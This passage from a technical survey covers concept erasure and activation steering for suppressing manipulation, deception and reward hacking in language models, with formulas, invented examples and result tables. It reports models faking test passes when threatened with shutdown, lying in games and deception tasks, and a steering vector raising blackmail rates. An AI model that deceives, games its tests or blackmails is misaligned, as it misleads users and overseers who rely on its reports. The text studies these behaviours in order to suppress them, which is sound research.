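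Many edits meet this condition, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least on average. Let *d* be the difference between the two groups' average activations, *μ* the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. For a yes-or-no label, the formula simplifies to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *d* · [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹*d*].

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE is the same as removing the single direction *d* if the activations have an average of zero, a variance of 1 and no correlation with each other. Otherwise, LEACE takes correlations into account and moves both groups to the overall average. If half the replies are honest and average 1, and the other half are manipulative and average 5, both groups end up averaging 3. The two groups move equally far towards each other, so LEACE makes replies harder to tell apart rather than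 making them honest.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then do no better than guessing at the person's gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from a single layer. LEACE did this by removing 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some of the information behind.

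When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random dimensions left the error at 0.69, so the model relied heavily on part-of-speech information. This result may not carry over to manipulation, which appears in few sentences, whereas every sentence has parts of speech. Belrose and colleagues called for tests of whether erasing much narrower concepts changes the model's behaviour as intended.

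### Nonlinear erasers

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. If all honest replies score 0 and manipulative ones score −1 or 1 equally often, both groups average 0, but squaring the score separates them perfectly. Neural networks can compute functions like this, so a model may still be able to use a concept after LEACE has erased it.

Several later methods try to block nonlinear classifiers too, but they often protect only against the type of classifier they were designed for. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim for full statistical independence. Where LEACE requires zero covariance between the activations and the label, their method, Obliviator, aims for

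Cov(*f*(*X*), *g*(*Z*)) = 0

for all functions *f* and *g* in a very large class. It combines these covariances into one measure of dependence and lowers it in small steps, while trying to preserve other information.

In Akbari and colleagues' tests on gender and race, the best earlier method left classifiers' accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance in one setting, and Obliviator reduced it to about chance. Obliviator lost more useful information when they didn't specify which task the representations would be used for. They measured what classifiers could recover from stored representations, so their results don't show how a chatbot would write after such an edit. Belrose and colleagues doubt that a general solution exists, because in the worst case a model could store a concept in encrypted form.

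### What a yes-or-no label leaves behind

Gender and part of speech usually have fairly clear labels. With a graded concept, the developer has to choose where to split the cases, and the eraser removes only what is associated with that split. The following example is invented.

Suppose four equally common replies are manipulative to degrees *z* of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The model represents each reply with two activations, *z* and (*z* − 1/2)². The second activation is larger for clearly manipulative and clearly non-manipulative replies than for borderline ones. The developer labels a reply manipulative if *z* is above 1/2.

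| Degree | Label | Activations before | Activations after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | (0, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/4) |
| 1/3 | No | (1/3, 1/36) | (1/2, 1/36) |
| 2/3 | Yes | (2/3, 1/36) | (1/2, 1/36) |
| 1 | Yes | (1, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/4) |

The first activation averages 1/6 for replies labelled "no" and 5/6 for those labelled "yes", so LEACE replaces its every value with the overall average of 1/2. The second activation averages 5/36 in both groups and is uncorrelated with the first, so LEACE doesn't change it. After the edit, plain advice and blatant lies have identical activations, but a linear classifier with a threshold of 0.1 on the second activation can still separate the borderline replies from the clear ones without error.

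A nonlinear eraser such as Obliviator would also leave the second activation in place, because the activation is independent of the label. Within each group, it is 1/4 half the time and 1/36 half the time. Replacing the labels with degrees doesn't help LEACE either. Belrose and colleagues note that LEACE also works with numerical labels if the loss is squared error, but the second activation has zero covariance with *z*. Removing the second activation would take both a nonlinear eraser and labels that record the degree.

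The result also depends on where the developer draws the line between acceptable and manipulative replies. If only the reply with degree 0 counts as acceptable, LEACE removes a mixture of the two activations. Only one linear score remains, up to scaling and a constant, and it gives the four replies 0, −2, −1 and 3. Both groups have the same average, 0, as LEACE requires, but the score still ranks the three replies labelled manipulative by degree.

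This score also shows a limit of LEACE's guarantee. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have equal averages and still be informative under AUROC, which measures ranking rather than expected loss. Only one of the three manipulative replies scores above the acceptable one, so the AUROC is 1/3, and reversing the sign of the score raises it to 2/3. A detector may therefore still rank the erased activations better than chance.

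### Subtracting a direction that predicts cheating

A developer who wants to suppress manipulation cares more about what the model does than about what a classifier can read from its edited activations. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment in which the classifier's results did not match the model's behavior.

The experimenter told Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, that it had failed a coding test seven times and would be shut down if it failed again. The model could try to solve the problem honestly or fake a pass, for example by changing a setting. Probes that read the activations just before the model answered predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. On conditions the probes hadn't been trained on, with a different task or a different emotional push, the AUROC fell to about chance (0.49 to 0.52). The probes had mostly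 learned to recognise conditions in which the model often cheated.

The experimenter also trained a probe on the activations during the answers, which separated cheating from honest answers well within a condition. Subtracting its direction from the activations for every word hardly changed how often the model cheated. Two versions of Claude judged the answers:

| Condition | Cheating according to Sonnet 4.6 | Cheating according to Opus 4.7 |
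|---|---|---|
| First task | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
| First task, with "calm" and "confident" vectors added | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
| Second task, with the same vectors added | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |

The average change was zero when Sonnet judged the answers and a fall of about 9 percentage points when Opus did, with nearly all of the fall coming from one condition. This is weak evidence because each condition had only 30 to 50 answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a 20-point change in any one condition. The judges' results also differed widely, with one classifying 80% of the answers as cheating and the other classifying 33% of the same answers that way. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models.

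Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a more controlled experiment. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely when asked whether factual statements were true, and studied a probe for truth. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network in which only a few features are active at a time. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe's direction lined up with them, and again by how much a small change in them affected the model's answer. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

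Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a larger difference in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the features specific to the probe changed none of the model's predictions, while removing those specific to the model's output changed all of them.

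The flips didn't make Gemma more honest. In a test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way. The model's accuracy, which was 40% under the instruction to deceive, did not improve. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features carried evidence that a statement was true, so removing them pushed the model towards "false" whether or not the statement was true.

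### Results for deception and reward hacking

Other experiments that removed or suppressed features had mixed results. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), suppressing ten deception features in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made every deceptive response non-deceptive. But amplifying the same features also made half of the deceptive responses non-deceptive. This should not have happened if the features simply controlled deception, so part of the change may have come from disrupting the model.

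Two studies of Llama 3.3 70B reached different conclusions, though both used a feature labelled as tactical deception and misdirection. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), the model scored 0.44 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, when the researchers suppressed deception features, and 0.20 when they amplified them. Amplification may have caused some of this gap by making answers worse, and repeating a misconception isn't necessarily lying.

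In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had a model play a game that it could win by lying about which team it was on. They turned down more than 100 features related to deception, but the model kept lying. When they turned down a feature for bananas, it stopped mentioning bananas. Changing identity-related features often sent it into repetitive, incoherent loops. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary. Language models had labelled the features automatically, and most of the supposed deception features checked in another model were inactive while it lied, so the labels may have been wrong. Mentions of bananas are also easier to recognise from the words alone than lies are.

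Suppression may not last if the model keeps learning. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) removed deception features from a model and then trained it on deceptive text, repeating this ten times. The model's ability to deceive kept returning, while its general language ability got worse. Because the retraining used only deceptive text, the model may have relearned how to deceive rather than kept a hidden copy of the skill.

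Results have been better for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with faulty tests that it could only pass by cheating. They limited the activations along a hacking direction:

*h*′ = *h* − max(0, *h* · *v* − τ)*v*.

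This method leaves activations unchanged when their score is below the threshold τ and lowers any higher score to τ. The model went from cheating on 27% of problems to 3% or less, with no significant loss in its ability to solve ordinary problems. Written instructions against reward hacking worked about as well, reducing cheating to 2%, although Meek and colleagues expect instructions to become less effective in long tasks.

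Their direction may have worked partly because they built it by contrasting passages in which the model decided to cheat with passages in which it explicitly declined. Both kinds of passage usually come shortly before the model acts, so the contrast cancels out much of what they share. If they had compared the cheating passages with the rest of the model's reasoning, the direction would also have represented being about to act. However, they tested only one model and mainly one kind of task.

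Erasing a concept can have side effects that the main results don't show. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), removing the relevant directions cut reward hacking by 26 percentage points and only lowered coding accuracy in a separate test from 0.61 to 0.59. But where the model could have cheated, the edit also suppressed some honest behaviour, and ordinary failures increased. Adding an honesty direction can have similar side effects. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), this cut deceptive outcomes from 50% to 27%, but 13 of 48 previously honest runs became deceptive.

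Removing a random direction is also a useful comparison, because almost any edit changes the text. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a fitted direction reduced the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed the wording of more than 40 responses in each test but left 19 and 23 derailed, so the choice of direction clearly mattered here.

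### Why predicting a behaviour and causing it can come apart

A probe may detect a circumstance that often accompanies the behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. In the cheating experiment, the probes applied to activations before the answer mostly detected the experimental condition. A probe for manipulation might learn to detect conversations about expensive products, because salespeople use more pressure in them. Subtracting that probe's direction could make the assistant vaguer about prices without reducing the sales pressure.

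A model may also store the same information in several directions, as in Jiang's example. He found that removing a single direction often had almost no effect on a model that kept track of whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. But two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy above chance when he removed 256 directions found by repeated probing, and less than 3% when he removed 256 random directions, so they did need the information. So if removing one direction doesn't stop a model from cheating, the model may still be using the information the probe detects.

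A model's behaviour can also change when the concept has not been erased. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced a model's accuracy by nearly a third, even though a new probe could still recover the bracket count perfectly. The edit had left the information in place but disturbed the form in which the model used it. Jiang recommends training a new probe after every removal, before drawing conclusions from a change in behaviour or the lack of one.

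The choice of layer also matters, because a layer may hold a clear record of a decision that earlier layers have already made, and erasing the record there doesn't undo the decision. In every pretrained model that Jiang swept layer by layer on the bracket task, a probe read the count best at a later layer than the one where removing the probe's direction did the most damage.

Finally, some behaviours require information that changing a model's activations can't supply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that one direction could control whether a model refused to answer, but found no comparable control for whether it answered correctly. A model can begin a refusal to any question, but it needs the relevant fact to answer correctly. Similarly, subtracting a direction for deceptive omission can't make the retailer's assistant disclose the battery life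 if nobody has given it that figure.

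## Steering a trait up or down by degrees

Steering lets the developer choose how far to move a reply's score, whereas removing a direction gives every reply the same score. If the retailer's assistant is too pushy, the developer could turn the trait down slightly, read some replies and turn it down further if needed. This only works if a small change in the setting makes a small change in the text, and if turning the trait down reduces every kind of pushiness.

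### The recipe

The most common method, contrastive activation addition, starts from the average difference *v* between the activations for the two sides of each contrast pair. While the model generates a response, a few lines of code change its activations at one or more layers to

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

If *v* keeps its original length, a coefficient of α = 1 moves the activations by the average gap between the two groups, and α = −1 moves them equally far the other way. Researchers often rescale *v*, so a coefficient of 1 can mean a small change in one paper and a large one in another.

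In this basic version, the code adds the same vector for every input, whether the model is lying or giving someone a recipe.

### The coefficient as a dial

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what the coefficient does in a simplified model where every word belongs to exactly one concept. For each possible next word *z*, let *M*(*z*) be the average logarithm of its probability in texts with the concept, minus the same average in texts without it. In this model, steering changes the probability of *z* from *p*(*z*) to

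*p*(*z*) e^(α*M*(*z*)) / Σ *p*(*z*′) e^(α*M*(*z*′)),

where the sum runs over all words and keeps the total at 1.

Suppose *M* is 1 for every word that belongs to the concept and 0 for every other word, and that the concept's words together start with a probability of 10%. Coefficients of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 then raise that probability to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94%. The curve is S-shaped, like Hampton's function for membership. Raising the coefficient from 2 to 3 adds 24 percentage points, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 8.

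If *M* varies between the concept's words, raising the coefficient makes most of them more likely at first and then less likely, because the words with the highest *M* take probability from the rest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues examined which words become most likely in real models when the coefficient is extremely high. They included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "absurd", "thieves" and "truth" for lying. Although a text full of joyful words is usually joyful, one that mentions thieves and truth isn't necessarily a lie.

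They also proved that steering always makes their theoretical model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small coefficients α, the added error grows with α², so doubling the coefficient roughly quadruples it. In a real model with a very large coefficient, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

In tests on eleven language models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled many answers and had a judge model decide whether each one showed the concept. The share of answers that showed it mostly followed an S-curve as steering strength increased. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also found S-curves, though the pattern broke down at large steering coefficients. But these curves don't show that steering controls the degree of a trait. If the trait is gloominess, for example, a share of 50% could mean that every answer is moderately gloomy,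 or that half are very gloomy and the rest are normal.

The evidence for style is better. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) mapped a seven-point scale for attributes such as formality to steering coefficients from −10 to 10, with the midpoint leaving the model unchanged. A judge rated how strongly each text showed the attribute. On 30 of 35 dimensions, the ratings responded more strongly to the steering coefficient than to an instruction such as "formality: 2/7", though the seven steps may not be evenly spaced.

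Habits of AI agents respond less regularly. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered an agent along five traits and found three patterns:

- Autonomy and deference increased smoothly with the coefficient until the output suddenly collapsed.
- With eagerness to use tools, medium coefficients made the agent perform worse, while high ones produced a new and stable kind of behaviour.
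- With persistence and risk calibration, higher coefficients only stopped the agent from asking the user questions, without making it do anything else instead.

Neither the vector's length nor the accuracy of the probe it came from predicted which pattern a trait would follow, so a developer would have to test each trait at many settings.

Steering every case by the same amount can also erase differences between cases. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, studied how strongly a weak word suggests that a stronger one doesn't apply. "Some pets sleep" strongly suggests that not all of them do, whereas "the soup is warm" rarely suggests that it isn't hot. Cho shifted four models' representations of such sentences towards the stronger reading ("not all", "not hot") and checked which reading they resembled more. When every word pair got the same push, the results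 had almost no correlation with the original differences between pairs (−0.02 to 0.05). The correlations were 0.27 to 0.39 when the push depended on how strong the suggestion was for each pair.

Adding the same vector to all the representations doesn't bring them any closer together. The differences probably disappeared because Cho counted only which reading was nearer, and a large push takes most cases past the point where that changes. Graded pushes did better, but they depend on someone supplying the grades beforehand. Cho worked with stored representations rather than generated text, so it's unclear how much of this a reader would notice.

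### Fifty behaviours in one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested the recipe on 50 behaviours, including personality traits, formatting habits, impressions of famous people, and misalignment behaviours such as deception and manipulation. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that encourage the opposite or something neutral, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They built a vector from these 200 examples and added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

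As Bas and Novak raised the coefficient from 1 to 20, the trait score rose, peaked at a low to moderate coefficient, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout. This fits the S-curves because strong steering can keep making manipulative words more likely while the text the judge reads becomes too jumbled to manipulate anyone.

They also compared steering with simply telling the same model to take on the behaviour:

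| Kind of behaviour | Trait score with steering | Trait score with prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did slightly better than prompting on misalignment, but it made answers much less relevant and coherent. Across all behaviours, relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. Many steered answers drifted off topic and never addressed the user's question.

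Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. A vector for Marie Curie may make the model sound earnest and scientific without making it talk about radium. This is plausible, but their results don't all rank the behaviours the same way. When they varied the coefficient, characters and formatting habits peaked highest, while personality and misalignment peaked lower and declined sooner. The ranking may therefore depend on the settings, and they tested only one small model and one layer.

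The experiment also tested only whether steering can bring a trait out. Developers who worry about manipulation want to suppress it, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. A polite model can become much more manipulative but only slightly less so. Poor text quality lowers the score when the aim is to produce manipulation, but it can look like success when the aim is to remove it, as with the badly damaged image generators.

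### Turning deception down

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) steered Llama-3.1-70B toward and away from deception, using separate vectors for fabrication (making false claims) and omission. Some prompts gave the model a reason to deceive but did not instruct it to. GPT-4.1 Mini scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for vectors that came from conversations in which the model had been instructed to deceive.

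| Kind of deception | Coefficient −1 | No steering | Coefficient +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 1.3 | 6.2 | 84.8 |
| Omission | 17.4 | 49.7 | 75.5 |

Steering could both raise and lower the trait. When the prompt told the model to fabricate, steering reduced fabrication from 92.8 to 6.9. Coefficients above 1 or below -1 made the text less coherent.

Fabrication was rare without steering, so Luikham looked separately at the few scenarios in which the model had fabricated an answer. Steering made the model answer honestly in about 97% of them, compared with 35% for random vectors of the same strength. Disturbing the model in almost any way was therefore enough to remove a good part of the fabrication.

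These averages don't show whether suppression happens by degrees. An omission score of 17.4 could mean that a few answers hide a lot and the rest disclose everything, or that most answers leave out a little. The judge also sometimes gave a high omission score to an answer that left out an irrelevant detail. If steering makes the model list more facts of every kind, the judge may therefore overestimate how much more honest the model has become.

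A negative coefficient doesn't always do the reverse of a positive one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model on role-playing prompts that weren't used to make the vector. On one automatic measure, a coefficient of 2 moved the model towards deception by 0.349, and a coefficient of −2 moved it the same way by 0.116. A judge's ratings of the text followed a different pattern, so it isn't clear that readers would have found the answers more deceptive. Still, a developer who has only tested whether a vector can produce deception shouldn't assume that subtracting it will produce honesty.

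### Exact concepts can be harder to steer

Vague concepts might seem hard to steer because nobody can say exactly which cases they cover. Mathematical concepts, by contrast, have exact definitions, so a group is either abelian or not.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part*, steered two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using vectors for mathematical concepts. The vectors worked only in a narrow range of strengths, measured relative to the typical size of the activations. In the larger model, strengths from 0.15 to 0.55 moved the text's score for the concept in the intended direction. The range was narrower in the smaller model, and both models became incoherent above their ranges.

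Even within this range, the text hardly changed. On unrelated prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", the smaller model almost never mentioned the concept. When the text was already about a closely related concept, steering raised mentions of the concept's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words, but a judge didn't notice the difference.

Emotions are typical graded concepts, with no exact point where annoyance becomes anger. Emotion vectors seem far stronger. Gangloff cites a result by Sofroniew and colleagues in which a strength of just 0.05 raised a model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72% in one scenario. But the two studies used different models and layers and measured different effects, so Gangloff calls the comparison "only indicative".

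Gangloff also compared emotions and mathematics within the same two models. For each concept, Gangloff ranked all possible next words by how much the concept's vector raised their probability, then found the rank of the concept's name. In the larger model, the names of emotions had a median rank between 20 and 40. Mathematical names that are also everyday words, such as "ring", ranked between 1,900 and 3,700, and more technical names ranked between 16,000 and 29,000. Gangloff suggests that an emotion affects many of the words in a text, whereas mathematical texts on different subjects share most of their connecting words.

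Steering also works much better on some exact concepts than on others. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested concepts with two clear-cut answers each. Steering towards a particular continent raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, the typical change was less than 0.01. Odd and even numbers are at least as clearly defined as continents, so clarity of definition can't explain the gap.

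Billa found a better predictor of how well steering works. A model converts its last layer's activations into words, and Billa measured how often the same conversion gave the right answer when applied to an earlier layer. This rate predicted the effect of steering across 24 concepts, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Like Gangloff's ranking, it measures how closely the activations are tied to particular words.

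So a concept isn't hard to steer just because it comes in degrees. Pushiness may resemble an emotion, because it shows in many of a reply's words. Misleading truths may be more like mathematics, because they can use the same vocabulary as an honest description. "The battery keeps it at full power to the very end of the charge" misleads by leaving out the figure of twelve minutes.

### One vector for several kinds of behaviour

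Heterogeneity is a more serious obstacle. Here is an invented example with two activations, one for manipulation and one for warmth. Compared with plain advice, flattery adds (1, 2) to the activations because it is manipulative and warm. Threats add (1, −2) because they are manipulative and cold. If three out of four contrast pairs contain flattery and one contains a threat, the average difference is

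*v* = [3 · (1, 2) + (1, −2)] / 4 = (1, 1).

Subtracting *v* makes a flattering reply less manipulative and less warm, as intended. It also makes a threatening reply colder and moves it by −(1, 1) · (1, −2) = 1 along the direction that separates threats from plain advice. The reply becomes more like a threat, even though *v* is an average based partly on threats.

Steering often moves a model the wrong way on individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about its behaviour and attitudes. For each question, they checked whether steering raised the score of the answer that showed the behaviour relative to the answer that didn't. On average it did, but for about a third of the questions it lowered that score. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending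 on the behaviour.

The best predictor Braun and colleagues studied was directional agreement, meaning how closely the difference between the activations in each pair points in the direction of the average difference. They measured it by the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In the invented example, the cosine with *v* is 0.95 for a flattery pair and −0.32 for a threat pair. They found that sets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

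Steering also worked better where the two groups of activations overlapped less along the vector. Braun and colleagues compared the gap between the two groups' averages with the spread within each group. A large gap doesn't help much if the examples on both sides are widely scattered. Bas and Novak looked only at the size of the gap, which may be why they found practically no correlation (−0.045) between separation and success. In a longer thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour.

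In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) disagree with part of this diagnosis. They argue that a good direction often exists but that researchers miss it because they use the same layer for every concept, as both Braun and colleagues and Bas and Novak did. Robertson and colleagues instead searched for the best layer and coefficient separately for each of 20 concepts in three models. Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the highest directional agreement cut the average number of attempts needed to get close to the best result from 13.7 to 8.2.

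Some concepts were still hard to steer, and to explain this, Robertson and colleagues introduced a measure called concept granularity. They combined five pairs of prompts with 100 questions, which gave 500 differences per concept, and scaled each difference to length 1. They then averaged the cosines between these differences in three ways:

- γ is the average for two differences that come from the same question.
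- λ is the average for two differences that come from different questions.
- *A* is the average over all pairs of differences.

There are 500 · 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs of differences, and 1,000 of them come from the same question. This gives

*A* = 0.008γ + 0.992λ,

and granularity is

*G* = γ / *A*.

Because nearly all pairs come from different questions, *G* is close to γ / λ. It is about 1 if the direction is the same for every question, and larger if each question has its own direction.

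| γ | λ | *G* | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | One direction fits all questions |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.9 | Each question has a clear direction, but the directions differ |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | The differences disagree even for a single question |

Better prompts may be enough to fix the case in the bottom row, but they wouldn't fix the one in the middle row, where the prompts already agree with each other. Manipulation could easily fall in the middle row. Several prompts might all produce sales pressure in a conversation about a vacuum cleaner, then all produce attempts to make a lonely user feel guilty about leaving.

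Concepts with higher granularity tended to be harder to steer. Robertson and colleagues found a correlation of −0.46 between granularity and the best steering quality, a measure that reflected both the trait and the coherence of the text. They call it a Pearson correlation in the abstract and a Spearman correlation in the main text. If it is a Pearson correlation, granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in quality. High granularity is therefore a useful warning sign, but developers can't tell from it whether steering will work for a particular concept.

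Granularity compares clear examples of a concept with clear counterexamples. It contains no information about borderline cases so, despite its name, it doesn't measure whether a concept is graded. The customs list with ivory, fireworks and raw milk could have high granularity even though every item is either on the list or not. Formality is graded, but its granularity could be low if formal language differs from informal language in much the same way whatever the subject.

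Steering can also change one trait without changing others that seem to belong with it. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) steered a model towards narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Its score for claiming credit for a team's work rose from 2 to 4, but its scores for hiding a car's defect from a buyer and for letting a colleague take the blame stayed at 1. There may be separate directions for different kinds of lie. Steering against exploitation might therefore have no effect on whether the retailer's assistant leaves out the battery life.

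### What happens near the threshold

Developers can avoid changing honest replies, such as a soup recipe, by steering only when the trait's score passes a threshold. But this can treat two nearly identical replies very differently if their scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Suppose four replies have dishonesty scores of 1, 3.9, 4.1 and 8. Honest replies average 1, the reply that scores 8 is a blatant lie, and the two in the middle are borderline. The developer sets the threshold at 4. The table compares what five interventions would do to the scores.

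| Intervention | Honest reply | Borderline reply A | Borderline reply B | Blatant lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 8 |
| Subtract 4 from every score | −3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Remove the direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reset scores above 4 to 1 | 1 | 3.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mirror scores above 4 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Cap scores at 4 | 1 | 3.9 | 4 | 4 |

Subtraction keeps the order of the replies and the distances between them. But it leaves the blatant lie at 4, where the borderline cases were before, and pushes the honest reply to −3, well below the normal score for honesty. Subtracting enough to bring the lie down to 1 would push the honest reply to −6. Removing the direction erases all differences in score between the four replies.

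The reset leaves the honest reply alone and fully corrects the lie, but borderline reply A is now the most dishonest of the four. It was originally slightly more honest than reply B, but B's score was just above the threshold and dropped by 3.1, while A's was just below it and didn't change. If adding or removing a single word changes a reply's score by 0.2, that edit can determine whether the reply gets the full correction or none.

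Mirroring moves a score as far below the threshold as it was above it, so the two borderline replies keep similar scores. But it also reverses the order of the scores above 4, and the blatant lie then scores as more honest than the honest reply. A cap neither reverses the order nor creates a jump, but the lie still scores only about as dishonest as a borderline reply.

The reset and the mirror come from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. Let *v* have length 1, let ρ = *h* · *v* be the dishonesty score and let τ be the threshold. If ρ is above τ, the reset changes the activations to

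*h*′ = *h* + (*s* − ρ)*v*,

where *s* is the target score, and the mirror changes them to

*h*′ = *h* − 2α(ρ − τ)*v*.

The reset and the mirror act only when ρ is above τ. Herbster and colleagues use an honesty score, so their versions act when the score is below the threshold. For the reset, α sets how many standard deviations the target *s* lies beyond the honest average. For the mirror, α = 1 gives an exact reflection and a higher value overshoots it.

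The example simplifies the method by moving the score of a finished reply, whereas the code checks each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model processes it. Changing one token can alter everything that follows, and a reply can mislead as a whole even if no single token passes the threshold. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how behaviour changes, because the table shows only changes in scores.

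### Experiments with selective honesty steering

Herbster and colleagues found their honesty direction using 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. One version of each scenario told the model to report truthfully and the other told it to deflect. They trained a classifier on the two sets of answers and took the direction and the threshold from it. Both are therefore based on clear cases of disclosure and deflection, not borderline ones.

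On 112 new scenarios with instructions to deflect, Llama 3.3 70B reached honesty scores of roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 with selective steering or with plain addition of the vector. Herbster and colleagues then used the same direction in other settings:

| Test | Without selective steering | With reset | With mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, share of honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| MASK, after training on risky financial advice | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
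| Among Us, games won by the crew | 49% | 95% | 80% |

In the game *Among Us*, two impostors have to lie to the rest of the crew to win, and the researchers steered only the impostors. The direction works outside the scenarios it came from. But the game's rules allow lying, and Smith and colleagues had doubted whether the role-play in MASK involves real deception. A gain on either test may partly mean that the model has become worse at playing a role.

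Herbster and colleagues also gave selective steering to an AI investigator trying to uncover behaviours other models had learned to hide. The investigator found about 80 to 90% of these behaviours, compared with about 40% when it used an earlier honesty-steering tool.

Selective steering's main advantage over plain addition was that it did less damage. Adding the vector everywhere made Llama worse on all three tests of general ability and more repetitive in long conversations. The mirror preserved the model's abilities best. The reset preserved them on a Qwen model but not on Llama when the target was honesty. Herbster and colleagues attribute the loss on Llama to its activations on ordinary questions, which are often near the honesty threshold or on the wrong side of it.

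This is the problem from the four-score example. The reset moves a harmless sentence with a score of 4.1 by 3.1, while the mirror moves it by only 0.2. A sentence about photosynthesis may score near the threshold because it has nothing to do with admitting or hiding a mistake, not because it is borderline dishonest.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested the reset in a game that distinguishes several kinds of deception. Two of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study. In the game, four AI agents choose between four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room". Only one agent knows which room that is, and nobody tells it to deceive the others.

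The researchers sort the agent's behaviour into eight categories. Three count as honest: naming the death room, hinting at the danger, and steering others away without giving a reason. Four count as deceptive: suggesting the death room to another agent, making a false statement, falsely offering to take the death room, and keeping quiet. The eighth covers runs that mix honesty and deception, which count as neither.

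Casey and colleagues steered Qwen3.6-27B at four strengths, with 49 runs at each. At the most effective strength, none of the runs counted as deceptive. Training the model to stay honest under pressure instead reduced the rate to 6%. Zero deceptive runs out of 49 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so steering wasn't clearly better than training. The agent also may not have given a full warning in every run, because an unexplained "let's go left" counts as honest and mixed runs don't count as deceptive.

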